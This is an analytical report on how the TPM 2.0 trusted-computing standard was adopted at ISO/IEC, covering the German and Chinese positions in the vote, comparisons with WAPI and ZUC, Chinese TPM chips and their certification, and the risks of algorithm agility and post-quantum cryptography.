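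China's ballot comments do not seem to be public, but those references give a clue to what China wanted. ISO/IEC 11889-2:2015 refers to every part of the five-part SM2 standard except the fourth, which covers public-key encryption. In 2020 the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) added SM2 encryption and decryption to a draft of its library. It said this addressed feedback from the 2015 ISO/IEC process and followed a proposal from members of its Greater China regional forum. The TCG did not say which country gave the feedback, but China seems the most likely source. If so, China approved the standard without the SM2 encryption it wanted, and Chinese members of the TCG pursued that afterwards.

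China had plausible reasons to vote yes. The standard gave Chinese algorithms international recognition before ISO and IEC had standardised them separately. It also gave Chinese chip makers a design they could sell abroad with American algorithms and at home with Chinese ones.

The vote also committed China to very little. ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, and China's ban on using foreign TPMs stayed in force for another two years. World Trade Organization members are expected to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, but the rules allow exceptions for national security. The yes vote is therefore good evidence that China found the specification acceptable, but much weaker evidence that it was willing to rely on foreign-made TPMs.

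### Germany's objections

Germany filed comments on the separate parts of the draft, and its proposed remedy in most cases was to withdraw the document. Some of the objections were procedural:

- The TCG had not put the 2009 edition through the periodic review that JTC 1's rules required. Germany argued that this alone ruled out accepting the new text as a revision.
- TPM 2.0 was much more complex than TPM 1.2, so a fast ballot left too little time to deal with countries' concerns.
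- The TCG had not worked openly enough with SC 27 or properly considered critical comments. Germany wanted JTC 1 to reconsider the TCG's status as a PAS submitter.

Germany's more important objections concerned who controls the chip. In August 2012, the German government had published requirements for trusted computing, under which owners should have complete control of their devices and a TPM should be off when delivered and stay off until its owner deliberately turned it on. Germany considered the 2009 edition compatible with these requirements and TPM 2.0 incompatible.

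A TPM 2.0 is on when the buyer receives it. Germany also complained that the owner could not switch it off completely, because the standard let the computer's manufacturer decide whether this was possible. An owner can disable the owner and endorsement key hierarchies, but the firmware controls its own hierarchy and can override the owner's settings. The draft was written on the assumption that the operating system would set the owner's passwords for the owner, but it did not require this or define who should hold them.

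In 2008, Germany's constitutional court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems. Germany doubted that a computer with a TPM 2.0 could comply with that right if someone other than the owner controlled part of the chip, and it worried that its government's computers might come under "alien control". The TCG had said the new design was partly meant to make remote management easier for corporate IT departments. Germany found this implausible, since those companies own their machines and could have managed them under the old design.

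Germany objected on privacy grounds that Direct Anonymous Attestation, which keeps a TPM's identity hidden, had become optional. A buyer could no longer assume that a chip sold as a TPM supported it.

The German criticism that applies most directly to the agreement with China was that very different chips can all conform to TPM 2.0. Germany pointed to the compliance clause, under which a TPM has to implement only the commands that the standard marks as mandatory. A manufacturer could therefore leave out the commands an owner would need to control the chip. The draft also recommended RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits but set no mandatory minimum, and it still allowed SHA-1. Germany concluded that conformity to the new standard no longer guaranteed the properties that had made the 2009 edition acceptable.

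The complaint about SHA-1 was weaker than those about control and conformity. It is hard to reconcile with Germany's wish to keep the 2009 edition in force, because TPM 1.2 had no other hash function, while TPM 2.0 let manufacturers stop using SHA-1. The complaints about control and conformity described the text correctly, and a buyer could not have fixed either problem by choosing better algorithms.

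Germany also proposed a remedy short of withdrawal. The TCG could define profiles for particular kinds of computer, with at least one profile restoring guarantees as strong as those of TPM 1.2. Independent evaluators could then check products against these profiles. This would have kept the library flexible while setting out the guarantees to owners in a separate document.

### Replies and concessions

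Neither the TCG nor Microsoft appears to have published a point-by-point answer to Germany's objections, and their general statements address only some of them.

Microsoft published *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) on the same day as the TCG's announcement. It praised TPM 2.0 for allowing a weak algorithm to be replaced and for providing a "privacy protected mechanism" to check remotely which software a computer has started. Microsoft described the development of TPM 2.0 as inclusive and collaborative, with open public review, and argued that the hardware requirements for Windows 10 allowed organisations to have tailored TPM deployments.

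Microsoft's point about algorithms is sound. Its point about privacy doesn't address the German objection, which was that manufacturers could leave the mechanism out. Tailoring helps a large customer such as a government, which can write its requirements into a contract, but it does little for someone buying one laptop.

In 2020, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) gave a better reason for leaving the chip on, explaining that every command a TPM 2.0 implements is always available, so application developers can rely on it wherever a TPM is present. Firmware has its own hierarchy so that manufacturers can use the chip whatever the operating system supports. This is a real benefit, since software companies have little reason to write for a security feature that most owners never turn on. But it puts availability ahead of the owner's consent, while Germany had put consent first.

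Germany's point about breadth appears in the published standard as an acknowledged limitation, in nearly the same terms. In its scope statement, ISO/IEC (2015) describes the TPM requirements as general and leaves any specific level of assurance out of scope. This approach "limits the guarantees provided by ISO/IEC 11889 itself", but lets manufacturers adapt the design to different needs. It is not clear whether the TCG added this sentence because of the German comments.

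Germany also seems to have obtained something more concrete. A new edition normally replaces the old one, but the catalogue page for ISO/IEC (2009) records that the first edition "exceptionally remains valid until 2025". According to the IEC's page for Part 3 of ISO/IEC (2009), this was to let stakeholders finish adapting the 2015 edition to their security and privacy objectives. The page doesn't name the stakeholders, but Germany had asked JTC 1 to keep the 2009 edition active, and its objections were about security and privacy. The arrangement let Germany keep citing the older text for ten years without preventing other countries from adopting the new one.

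### Whether breadth made agreement possible

Germany's criticism covers two kinds of flexibility, and only one of them was clearly necessary for agreement with China.

The standard almost certainly had to allow a choice of algorithms. If it had required RSA and SHA-256 in every chip, no chip with only Chinese algorithms could have conformed. China could still have voted for such a standard but would have had little use for it. Requiring the Chinese algorithms as well would have been no easier, since American and European manufacturers would have had to implement them for customers who did not want them.

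Russia's vote complicates this explanation. The TCG could not include Russian algorithms because some of their parameters were unspecified, yet Russia voted yes. It may have valued the possibility of adding them later, or seen no reason to object to a voluntary standard. Either way, a country could support the standard without having its own algorithms in it. TPM 1.2 also became an international standard without offering any choice of algorithm, so flexibility was not a condition of passing the ballot.

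The case for flexibility in owner control and privacy is weaker. The first TCM seems to have lacked anonymous attestation, so requiring it in every TPM could have been a problem for Chinese chips. But there is no sign that China objected to letting owners switch the chip off. Always-on TPMs mainly suited computer manufacturers and software companies. A stricter standard that kept the choice of algorithms might therefore have satisfied Germany on control and still won China's vote.

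But such a text would have been harder for the TCG to pass. Every mandatory feature gives some country or manufacturer a reason to object, and the PAS route offers few chances to negotiate a compromise. The TCG made most features optional, which moved these disputes into profiles, where each market could settle them separately. This made agreement easier to reach, but it also meant the countries had agreed on less.

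### WAPI and the 2006 ballot

China had already tried and failed to get a security standard, WAPI, approved by JTC 1. WAPI encrypts wireless networks and checks the identity of the devices on them. China made it a national standard in 2003 and announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to support it. The original Wi-Fi encryption, WEP, had serious flaws, so a replacement was reasonable. But the government had disclosed WAPI's technology to only 11 Chinese companies, and foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them. China shelved the requirement after the US government complained.

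China then proposed WAPI as an international standard, while the IEEE, the US-based engineering association behind Wi-Fi, put forward 802.11i, its own replacement for WEP. JTC 1 ran the two ballots in parallel. When they closed in March 2006, WAPI had 8 votes in favour and 17 against, according to IT World Canada, while 802.11i had 24 in favour and 3 against. At least five of WAPI's eight supporters therefore did not vote against 802.11i.

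Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* reported, citing the ballot documents, that countries that voted no were concerned that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and released too little information about it. China had declassified WAPI's cipher, SM4, only in January 2006, about two months before voting ended, so other countries' cryptographers had little time to examine it.

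China blamed politics and commercial pressure. A Chinese standards official told Xinhua that diplomatic relations with the United States had influenced the vote. The Chinese group behind WAPI accused the IEEE and Intel of rigging the vote and claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled ISO and its members, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*.

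WAPI's opponents certainly campaigned against it. InformationWeek reported that some ISO members commented on intense lobbying during the five-month ballot, and the IEEE's working group published detailed arguments against WAPI. The group also offered to work with China on harmonising WAPI with existing standards. But the secrecy was China's own decision, and it gave opponents their best argument.

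China's appeals failed. China proposed WAPI again in 2009, and a later draft dropped the requirement to use a Chinese cipher by letting users choose between AES and SM4. The United States and Britain still voted against the project. American experts argued that 802.11i already did everything WAPI did and more. China withdrew the proposal in 2011.

### ZUC and the LTE standard

ZUC, a stream cipher designed by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had a very different reception. A stream cipher encrypts data by combining it with a long sequence of pseudorandom bits. In 2009 China proposed ZUC to 3GPP, the partnership of standards organisations that specifies mobile networks, for use in 4G LTE. LTE already had two sets of algorithms for encrypting traffic and detecting changes to messages, one based on AES and one on the European cipher SNOW 3G. China wanted a third because it expected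 networks on its territory to use a Chinese design.

3GPP had outsiders examine ZUC before accepting it. A European group of specialists studied the algorithms first, then two teams of academic cryptographers did, and in 2010 the designers published them for anyone to attack. The public review found two flaws. Hongjun Wu and colleagues in Singapore showed that different starting values could make the cipher produce identical sequences, which would let an eavesdropper compare two encrypted messages. Researchers at France's cybersecurity agency found a way to forge the codes that protect messages from alteration. The designers fixed both flaws, and 3GPP accepted the revised algorithms in September 2011.

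LTE assigns each encryption algorithm a four-bit number, much like the identifiers in TPM 2.0. SNOW 3G had 0001 and AES had 0010, so ZUC received 0011. Phones and base stations must support the first two, while ZUC is optional. Chinese operators can select ZUC for phones that support it, and operators elsewhere can ignore it.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | WAPI in 2006 | ZUC in 2011 | TPM 2.0 in 2015 |
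|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | China | China | The TCG, founded by American companies |
| What it would do | Compete with 802.11i | Add a third option to LTE | Replace TPM 1.2 |
| Role of Chinese cryptography | Built in | Optional | Optional |
| Time for outside review | About two months for the cipher | More than a year | Several years for the Chinese algorithms |
| Result | 8 votes for, 17 against | Accepted | At least 23 votes for |

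Chinese origin alone does not explain WAPI's defeat in 2006, because ZUC was also Chinese and 3GPP accepted it five years later. Distrust of WAPI's cipher, SM4, does not explain it either, because many countries accepted SM4 as an optional part of TPM 2.0 in 2015.

Publishing the algorithms made a large difference. Outsiders found and corrected faults in ZUC because they had the full design. TPM 2.0 could include Chinese algorithms only after China had published them. With WAPI, China asked other countries to approve a system it had kept from most of their companies. But WAPI still failed at the second attempt, when SM4 had been public for more than three years and users could choose AES, so openness and a choice of algorithm were not enough.

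WAPI also duplicated a security protocol that already worked. Even if it had used AES, manufacturers would have had to support a second protocol to sell in China. By contrast, ZUC and the Chinese algorithms in TPM 2.0 fitted into designs that other countries already wanted, and anyone who did not need them could leave them out. Foreign companies lost nothing by agreeing to include them, and those with Chinese customers stood to gain.

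Three cases cannot prove this explanation, particularly since the organisations decide differently. Countries vote in ISO/IEC ballots, whereas 3GPP relies mostly on consensus among companies, including Chinese ones that buy and sell large amounts of network equipment. China's commercial weight in mobile technology had also grown between 2006 and 2011. Still, the explanation fits both WAPI failures and the two successes, while neither nationality nor secrecy alone fits all four.

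### The 2026 revision

JTC 1 has kept the 2015 text for longer than the TCG planned. In 2020 the TCG intended to start submitting a new edition late that year, but JTC 1 confirmed the existing one without changes on 6 May 2021, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2015). The TCG meanwhile continued to update its own library, so the international standard fell years behind the specification that chip makers use.

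A third edition is now in development. Germany's standards body, DIN, opened a national project on it in May 2026 and assigned it to a committee on information security and privacy (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 11889-1*, 2026). JTC 1 registered the draft of Part 1 for the enquiry stage on 21 July (ISO/IEC, Part 1 project page, 2026). The 12-week ballot on Part 2 opened on 22 September (ISO/IEC, Part 2 project page, 2026) and should close around 15 December. In its scope statement for the new Part 1, ISO/IEC still acknowledges that the standard's general approach limits its guarantees.

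This may be the last edition to use the PAS route. Rossi (2026) announced in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that a single adoption process would replace it on 5 October 2026. Committees were to apply the old rules until then, so the current ballot on Part 2, which opened 13 days before the change, began under them.

The new process gives critics a clearer power to stop a text but less chance to amend it. Under the ISO/IEC (2026) rules, the committee first holds a four-week ballot on whether to consider the document, and two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree. If the document then passes its main ballot, the chair reviews the technical comments. Comments that can wait are left for a future revision. If any require immediate changes, the adoption ends, unless the submitter has agreed to let the committee develop the text in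 the ordinary way. Submitters can still maintain the published standard themselves, but they must repeat the whole process for each revision.

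## What was built and certified after the vote

ISO/IEC 11889:2015 lets a manufacturer build one TPM for both China and the rest of the world, but PC and server makers still use different chips in China. The Chinese chips accept the same commands as Western ones, and a French agency has certified one of them. China still certifies cryptography under its own scheme, and it has developed its own architecture in which a second component supervises the whole computer.

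### Which chips support Chinese algorithms

A TPM does not need to support SM2, SM3 or SM4 to go into a PC. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft of version 1.07, lists all three as optional, along with the SM2 curve. Its mandatory algorithms and curves include RSA, AES, SHA-256, SHA-384 and two NIST curves.

The draft also allows a TPM with only one PCR bank, provided that the bank can use any hash function the chip supports. If the owner switched that bank to SM3, the chip would have no SHA-256 or SHA-384 measurements for an American verifier. A chip could therefore meet the profile without being able to keep records for Chinese and American verifiers at the same time.

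The best-documented Chinese maker is NationZ, a chip designer whose English name, according to Han Kun, is now Nsing Technologies. In its environmental, social and governance report for 2025, the company says it helped draft a version of TPM 2.0 with Chinese algorithms and helped get it adopted by ISO/IEC as the 2015 standard.

NationZ's current TPM is the NS350. *Security Target for NS350 v30* (Liu and Jia, 2024) lists only RSA, AES, SHA-1, SHA-256, SHA-384 and the NIST curves P-256 and P-384, with no Chinese algorithms. A security target defines the product and the protections evaluators test, and it covers a single version. NationZ probably sells other versions in China that support Chinese algorithms, because sensitive systems there have to pass assessments that favour those algorithms.

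The evidence for SM3 is firmer than for the other two. Chips with five PCR banks, one of them for SM3, caused an open-source bootloader to fail, so TPMs with SM3 are certainly in use.

### Separate parts for the Chinese market

Lenovo's server manuals differ on what customers in mainland China can install. According to *Enable TCM/TPM*, they cannot use the server's integrated TPM but can install a TCM or a NationZ TPM on an adapter card. *Enable TPM/TCM*, which covers another system, lists only the TCM for Chinese customers. *Enable TPM* covers a server that supports only TPM 2.0. It lists a TPM 2.0 adapter for Chinese customers and does not mention the TCM. The manuals are undated, but *Enable TPM* probably describes the newest server. If so, TPM 2.0 has replaced the TCM in at least part of Lenovo's range.

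Dell also has a part called the China Trusted Platform Module. Dell's *Trusted Platform Module support for Windows Server 2022 operating system* requires TPM 2.0 on certain servers that ship with that system, and allows the Chinese module to meet the requirement in China. An American operating system can therefore use a Chinese TPM on an American company's server.

The separate parts have outlasted the general ban on foreign TPMs, which mostly ended in 2017. Caution may be one reason. In a support article last updated in August 2025, Dell still suggested replacing a Chinese module with an ordinary TPM only "if allowed by Chinese law", and left customers to determine whether it was.

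There seem to be no reliable public figures for TPM shipments in China. NationZ (国民技术) calls itself one of the country's main suppliers of trusted computing chips and reports a high market share in its annual report, *2024 年年度报告全文* (2025), but gives no percentage. It sold about 341 million chips and related components in 2024, but that total also includes microcontrollers and payment chips.

NationZ's direct foreign sales of TPMs cannot have exceeded 31.7 million yuan in 2024, which the report gives as the company's total revenue from outside mainland China. That revenue was more than double the previous year's. Nearly all of it came from the chip business, where it made up about 5 percent of revenue. PC makers may also have bought chips in China and exported them inside computers.

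### Software support

The clearest practical benefit of a common standard is that Western software can operate NationZ chips without the kind of translation layer that the first TCM needed. wolfTPM, an open-source library for sending commands to TPMs, already supported an older NationZ chip, the Z32H330TC, and added support for the NS350 in version 3.6.0, according to wolfSSL's *wolfTPM supports NSING Technologies NS350*.

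Support for the Chinese algorithms is less consistent. The usual Linux command-line programs for TPMs accept SM3 but default to SHA-256, and tpm2-tools' *Supported Hash Algorithms* warns that a particular chip may not support every listed hash function.

The Linux kernel's TPM code also recognises SM3, under the name SM3_256. Chinese engineers can contribute to this shared software, but the Trusted Computing Group sets the names. In *tpm* (2021), a discussion on a kernel mailing list, Zhang, a developer at Alibaba, proposed using the more standard name, SM3. Ken Goldman, who took part in the group's work, replied that it had discussed the name in February 2020, when someone raised the possibility of a future 512-bit version. Goldman expected the group to keep SM3_256 because so many specifications and programs already used it, and Zhang accepted this.

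Virtual machines have a larger gap. They often use a software TPM, and libtpms is a widely used library that provides one. In November 2023 a developer called fly2x (2023), in *tpm2 add SM3 and SM4 support*, wrote a patch to add two of the three Chinese algorithms. The existing code had places for both, but the patch had to fix several faults:

- The code that saves the PCRs deliberately stopped the build if anyone turned on SM3.
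- The self-test for SM3 had no expected answer to compare with the result.
- One of the SM4 self-tests used the expected answer for AES.
- The SM4 test data had a missing semicolon, so the code could not have compiled with SM4 turned on.

Someone had evidently copied or written the code for the Chinese algorithms without running it in libtpms. The patch leaves both algorithms off by default and does not add SM2. A virtual machine that uses the patched library can record its software in an SM3 bank but must sign the quote with RSA or an American elliptic-curve algorithm.

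It can also be hard to find out what a product supports. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and similar machines, has a firmware TPM based on the Trusted Computing Group's sample code. A user asked on Nvidia's developer forum whether it supports SM2, SM3 and SM4. According to an automatic reply, the documentation does not mention them. A second reply pointed out that version 1.83 of the TPM library had added SM2 encryption, but Nvidia's firmware may not include that option. The thread closed without an answer.

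### Two systems of certification

Buyers can rarely inspect a TPM's silicon, so they rely on certificates from people who have. The main schemes test different things:

- **FIPS 140** is the American government's standard for cryptographic modules. It approves only algorithms that NIST accepts, which do not include SM2, SM3 or SM4.
- **Common Criteria** is an international framework. A laboratory examines a product against its security target, and a national agency issues the certificate. The assurance level, such as EAL4, indicates how thorough the examination was.
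- **China's commercial cryptography certification** tests products against Chinese standards and algorithms.

Western manufacturers often obtain the first two together. Future Electronics' *TPM 2.0 security chip provides comprehensive protection for consumer devices* lists both for the ST33KTPM2X, a TPM from STMicroelectronics.

The schemes also differ in how they treat random numbers, on which the secrecy of signing keys depends. According to Liu and Jia, the NS350's generator follows NIST publications. The current TCM standard from OSCCA (translated as "National Cryptography Administration" in the standard's English version) instead refers to a Chinese national standard for testing randomness.

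NationZ has nevertheless obtained Western certification for a Chinese chip. *NS350 v30 (TPM Firmware 30.30.9220.9488)* (2024), published by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, records an EAL4+ certificate valid from October 2024 to October 2029. A French laboratory run by Thales and the space agency CNES evaluated the chip. The "plus" includes a requirement to test the chip against attackers with moderate resources and skill. NationZ says in its annual report that it sought international certification to sell the chip worldwide.

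The certificate is good evidence that foreign experts can examine a Chinese TPM and that a Chinese company will let them. But it applies only to the evaluated hardware and firmware, whose documentation lists no Chinese algorithms. If NationZ sells a version with SM2 in China, the French certificate does not cover it. Some states recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates within limits, but China does not belong to that arrangement.

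A manufacturer that wants to sell one chip with both suites to both governments therefore has to pay for separate evaluations. Each government would have less assurance about the half of the chip that the other uses, because an American validation covers little about the SM2 code and a Chinese one covers little about the RSA code. A flaw in either half could still expose secrets that the two halves share.

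### Who signs the endorsement certificates

The ISO/IEC standard does not provide a worldwide certificate authority for TPMs, so each verifier decides which manufacturers to accept.

Liu and Jia report that each NS350 chip generates five endorsement key pairs, three for RSA and two for NIST curves, and that NationZ controls the authority that signs their certificates. They also report that a plant in Tainan, Taiwan, makes the silicon, and that sites in Chungli, Taiwan, and Suzhou, in mainland China, load the certificates. A verifier that accepts NationZ's root certificate therefore relies on a Chinese company's security at sites in both Taiwan and mainland China.

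None of the five keys uses SM2. The draft PC profile would allow an SM2 certificate only as an extra. The Trusted Computing Group does not require manufacturers to install endorsement certificates, but those that do must include one for a 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 key and one for a post-quantum key. A TCM, by contrast, uses SM2 and a Chinese certificate format.

Neither government appears to publish a list of TPM manufacturers that all verifiers must accept, and the standard leaves that policy decision open. An American company could add NationZ's root to its verifiers, and their existing software could then check an NS350's certificate. A Chinese operator could accept an American manufacturer's root in the same way. For a sensitive Chinese system, however, a certificate signed with RSA might fail the cryptography assessment, whoever issued it.

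Customers running ESXi, VMware's software for hosting virtual machines, could not turn on TPM-protected encryption on some of Dell's Chinese servers. Dell traced the problem to a NationZ module that had no endorsement certificates. The module could process TPM commands, but ESXi also needs those certificates to verify an individual server.

Some newer Chinese modules work with the feature, though not in two of the affected server models. The fault therefore came from how the manufacturer had prepared the part, not from Chinese cryptography.

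### Windows 11 in China

Microsoft released Windows 11 on 5 October 2021 and made TPM 2.0 a minimum requirement, but many Chinese PCs did not have one. Ye's *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* quotes a Weibo user who complained that Dell had removed the TPM from its Chinese laptops to comply with national policy.

Some Windows 11 upgrades failed for reasons other than the TPM. unwire.hk (2021) quotes a user whose sixth-generation Intel processor was too old for Windows 11, with or without a TPM. None of the coverage gives the number of PCs that had a suitable processor and lacked only a TPM.

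Both reports cited the ban on foreign TPMs as the cause. The ban was out of date by then, but many of the PCs were older. The regulator still had to approve each model until 2020, so an unapproved TPM could have caused legal trouble even in a PC from 2018 or 2019. Manufacturers also had little reason to redesign their Chinese models before Windows required the chip.

The requirement did not favour foreign manufacturers as such, because a PC with a TPM 2.0 from the Chinese company NationZ could meet it. A PC with only a TCM could not, even though the TCM did a similar job.

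Microsoft had already allowed exceptions. Windows Latest (2021) quotes a Microsoft document from June 2021 that let manufacturers ship some systems without an enabled TPM if Microsoft approved. The exception covered special-purpose commercial systems, custom orders and customers with their own Windows image. Windows 11 would also run in virtual machines without a TPM check.

The quoted text names no country. According to Verdict's *Windows 11 broken in China due to security chip requirement*, William Li, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said these versions were for countries that restrict foreign encryption, "namely China and Russia". Li's explanation is plausible, but the wording would equally cover a factory controller or a bank terminal in any country.

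Winaero's *Users in China may encounter Windows 11 upgrade issues* reported that the exceptions were for large corporate customers and that everyone else had to bypass the check. According to unwire.hk, Microsoft then began to tolerate upgrades on PCs that did not meet the requirements. The official workaround still needed at least a TPM 1.2, so it did not help PCs with no TPM.

### A Windows edition for the Chinese government

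Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 China Government Edition* (2017) describes a version of Windows for Chinese government offices. It is a modified Enterprise edition that leaves out features such as OneDrive and lets the government manage updates and the data Windows sends out, and use its own encryption algorithms. Microsoft developed it with the state-owned electronics group CETC through a joint venture, CMIT. The first customers were China's customs service, the city of Shanghai and the security company Westone, according to *Microsoft Just Built A Special Version of Windows For China* (Vanian, 2017).

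CMIT markets the edition to government departments and operators of critical infrastructure, and provides updates and activation from within China. These customers are the most likely to need Chinese cryptography, so Microsoft could serve them without changing Windows for everyone else.

Digital Trends linked this edition to the TPM exception because a government version of Windows is an obvious example of a custom image. Microsoft's announcement does not mention TPMs, so the link is an inference. In any case, China got its own algorithms and control over updates by negotiating a separate product. The TPM standard could not have provided them.

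### The TPCM and trusted computing 3.0

China has also developed the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM), which starts before the rest of the computer, measures it and can intervene. A TPM, by contrast, responds to commands and records the measurements software sends it, but does not act on them. Chinese documents call the TPCM architecture "trusted computing 3.0", which is not a later version of TPM 2.0.

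openEuler, a Linux distribution that Huawei started, divides the computer into two parts. The computing module runs the operating system and applications. The protection module contains the TPCM, which has its own processor, memory and operating system, and a TCM that does the cryptography. A manufacturer can supply the TPCM as a card, as a chip or as a design to build into a larger chip.

Protection works in stages:

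1. The TPCM's firmware measures the protection module and then the computing module's firmware.
2. As openEuler starts, its boot software extends the measurements to the bootloader, the kernel and the small file system that the kernel loads first.
3. While the computer runs, an agent in the operating system collects code and data from the programs under protection and sends them to the TPCM.
4. Software in the protection module compares this information with its policies and decides what to do.
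5. A central management server supplies the policies and approved values, and receives reports.

*Trusted Computing Framework*, from Huawei's Kunpeng server processor line, describes the same arrangement and adds that the system can restrict a computer to an approved list of software. If someone alters the kernel on an ordinary PC, the TPM records the change but the altered kernel still runs, whereas a TPCM with a suitable policy could block it.

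That is a security advantage, particularly for a server that nobody is checking remotely. One weakness is that the agent runs inside the operating system it helps to check, so malware that controlled the kernel could try to feed it false data. openEuler's design partly addresses this by also giving the TPCM its own connection to the computing module.

Intervention also gives more power to whoever writes the policies. Germany objected to TPM 2.0 because a manufacturer could keep control of part of the chip. A TPCM can go further by restricting which programs the owner can run, and openEuler leaves the management server to an outside vendor. A foreign verifier would have to trust the TPCM's firmware and policies as well as the TCM's keys.

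It is hard to judge how widely the architecture is used. openEuler's documentation lists only one supported server, Huawei's TaiShan 200 model 2280, with one particular management card. This suggests that the TPCM was still a specialised feature when openEuler wrote the documentation, although other suppliers may support more machines.

China is still writing its own trusted computing standards a decade after the 2015 vote. On 15 July 2025 its cybersecurity standards committee announced a plan to revise the recommended standard for trusted computing on servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended national standard*. It is unclear from the plan whether the revision will bring servers closer to TPM 2.0 or rely more on the TPCM.

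### One interface, separate trust

The 2015 standard produced a common interface and a partly connected market. It did not produce a common basis of trust.

| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
| Commands and data formats | Largely shared, and the newer TCM follows much of the same design |
| Algorithms | Both suites have a place in the library, but the PC profile requires only the American one |
| Chips on sale | NationZ sells TPM 2.0 chips in China and abroad, while Dell and Lenovo use separate parts for China |
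| Certification | Separate, although France has certified a Chinese chip |
| Endorsement certificates | Manufacturers sign their own, and verifiers choose which to accept |
| Control of the computer | China has its own architecture, the TPCM |

The shared layers are those where agreement saved money and required little trust. A software company that supports one more TPM gains customers without having to trust the chip. Certification and endorsement certificates exist to establish that a chip can be trusted, and for these each country still relies mainly on institutions it can supervise. The main exception is the French certificate, which NationZ had a commercial reason to seek.

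## Risks of algorithm choice and the move to post-quantum cryptography

Algorithm agility let China and the United States share a specification, but it also made TPMs harder to test and gave attackers more algorithms to choose from. Both problems have known remedies. Post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, is a harder problem because the new algorithms don't fit the TPM's existing commands.

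### More combinations to test

Suppose a TPM supports both the P-256 suite and the SM2 suite. A caller chooses a hash for the key's Name, a hash for signing, a signature method, a curve and a PCR bank. With two options for each, there are 2^5 = 32 combinations, and only two come entirely from one country's suite. The chip has to handle or correctly refuse the other 30.

In the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (RFC 7696), Housley (2015) compares giving each algorithm its own number, as TPM 2.0 does, with giving one number to a whole suite. A suite number guarantees that the algorithms work together, but the list of suites grows quickly as new algorithms appear. Separate numbers keep the list short, but software must determine which combinations are acceptable.

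Housley also warns that rarely used code can contain undetected bugs. The faulty SM4 self-test in libtpms is an example. Housley advises measuring which algorithms people use and removing the rest. That is difficult with national algorithms, because one that hardly anyone uses worldwide may be compulsory in a single country.

### The weakest accepted algorithm

If a verifier accepts quotes signed with either ECDSA or SM2, an attacker only has to break one of them. An American verifier that adds SM2 for Chinese chips therefore takes on the risks of both. It can limit the damage by recording which algorithm each device uses, so that a break in SM2 exposes only the devices that depend on it.

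In a downgrade attack, an attacker steers two parties towards a weak algorithm while they are agreeing on which one to use. Suppose a verifier asks a computer which PCR banks it has, and malware replies that it has only SHA-1. The TPM identifies the bank in the signed quote, so the malware can't pass off a SHA-1 quote as a SHA-256 one. But a verifier that accepts SHA-1 will still accept the quote.

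Multiple banks create another risk even if every algorithm is sound, because firmware may fail to extend one of the banks and leave it open to false measurements. Some computers have had similar faults. Owners can reduce the risk by turning off banks they don't need, and manufacturers can test every bank after each firmware change. A verifier should rely only on a bank that the firmware is known to extend.

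### Mandatory algorithms, protected negotiation and retirement dates

Housley recommends a small set of strong mandatory algorithms, listed in a separate document that a committee can revise without changing the main protocol. TPM 2.0's division between library and profile fits this advice well. Ideally, two suites would be mandatory, so that a replacement is already in use if the first one fails. They must differ enough that one mathematical advance would not break both.

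Housley is more wary of national algorithms and recommends that servers turn them off by default, arguing that they may lack wide public review and can force manufacturers to make incompatible products for different countries, at much greater cost. The point about cost is fair, given that Dell and Lenovo still use separate parts in China. But to a Chinese operator, AES and P-256 are also algorithms that a foreign government standardised. A more even-handed rule would have each verifier turn on only the algorithms that its own policy requires.

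*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a NIST white paper that Housley co-wrote, repeats much of this advice. Both documents recommend protecting the negotiation of algorithms against tampering. The algorithm that provides this protection should be at least as strong as any the two sides might choose, because an attacker who breaks it can influence every other choice.

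Old algorithms also need retirement dates, because operators rarely remove them voluntarily. Barker and colleagues give two examples of how long this can take:

- **Triple DES:** NIST standardised AES, its replacement, in 2001 but did not disallow Triple DES until 2024.
- **SHA-1:** researchers weakened it in 2005, and NIST urged federal agencies in 2006 to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. NIST now recommends completing the transition by the end of 2030.

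The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) labels algorithms it wants to phase out as "Legacy", but doesn't attach a date to the label. Certificates offer a firmer deadline, since a verifier can reject a key once its certificate expires. But a certificate authority's own certificate may last for decades, and if verifiers stop accepting its signature algorithm, every certificate beneath it also becomes invalid.

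### Why RSA, P-256 and SM2 would fail together

RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, and elliptic-curve signatures on the difficulty of finding the private key d from the public key Q = dG. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems by finding a repeating pattern in a function. For an elliptic curve, the function takes two numbers:

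`f(a, b) = aG + bQ = (a + bd)G`

Reducing a by d and increasing b by 1 gives the same point:

`f(a - d, b + 1) = (a - d + bd + d)G = f(a, b)`

In the earlier SM2 example with n = 23 and d = 7, f(10, 0) and f(3, 1) both equal 10G. The second input rises by 1 and the first falls by 7, the private key. An ordinary computer would need about 2^128 steps to find such a match on a 256-bit curve. A quantum computer can apply f to a superposition of inputs and use a Fourier transform to extract this pattern in far fewer steps.

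The same method works on RSA. For example, 15 can be factored using the powers of 7. When divided by 15, they leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half that period gives 7^2 = 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively.

The attack works whatever a curve's coefficients are, so it doesn't matter whether P-256's seeds were chosen honestly or how China chose the coefficient in SM2. Supporting both suites doesn't protect against it either, because one advance would break both. They therefore fail Housley's test for a good fallback.

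Hash functions and block ciphers are much less exposed to quantum attacks, so PCR banks that use SHA-256 or SM3 can stay as they are. The best general quantum attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key would need about 2^64 steps, mostly one after another. AES has a version with a 256-bit key for extra safety, while SM4 supports only 128-bit keys.

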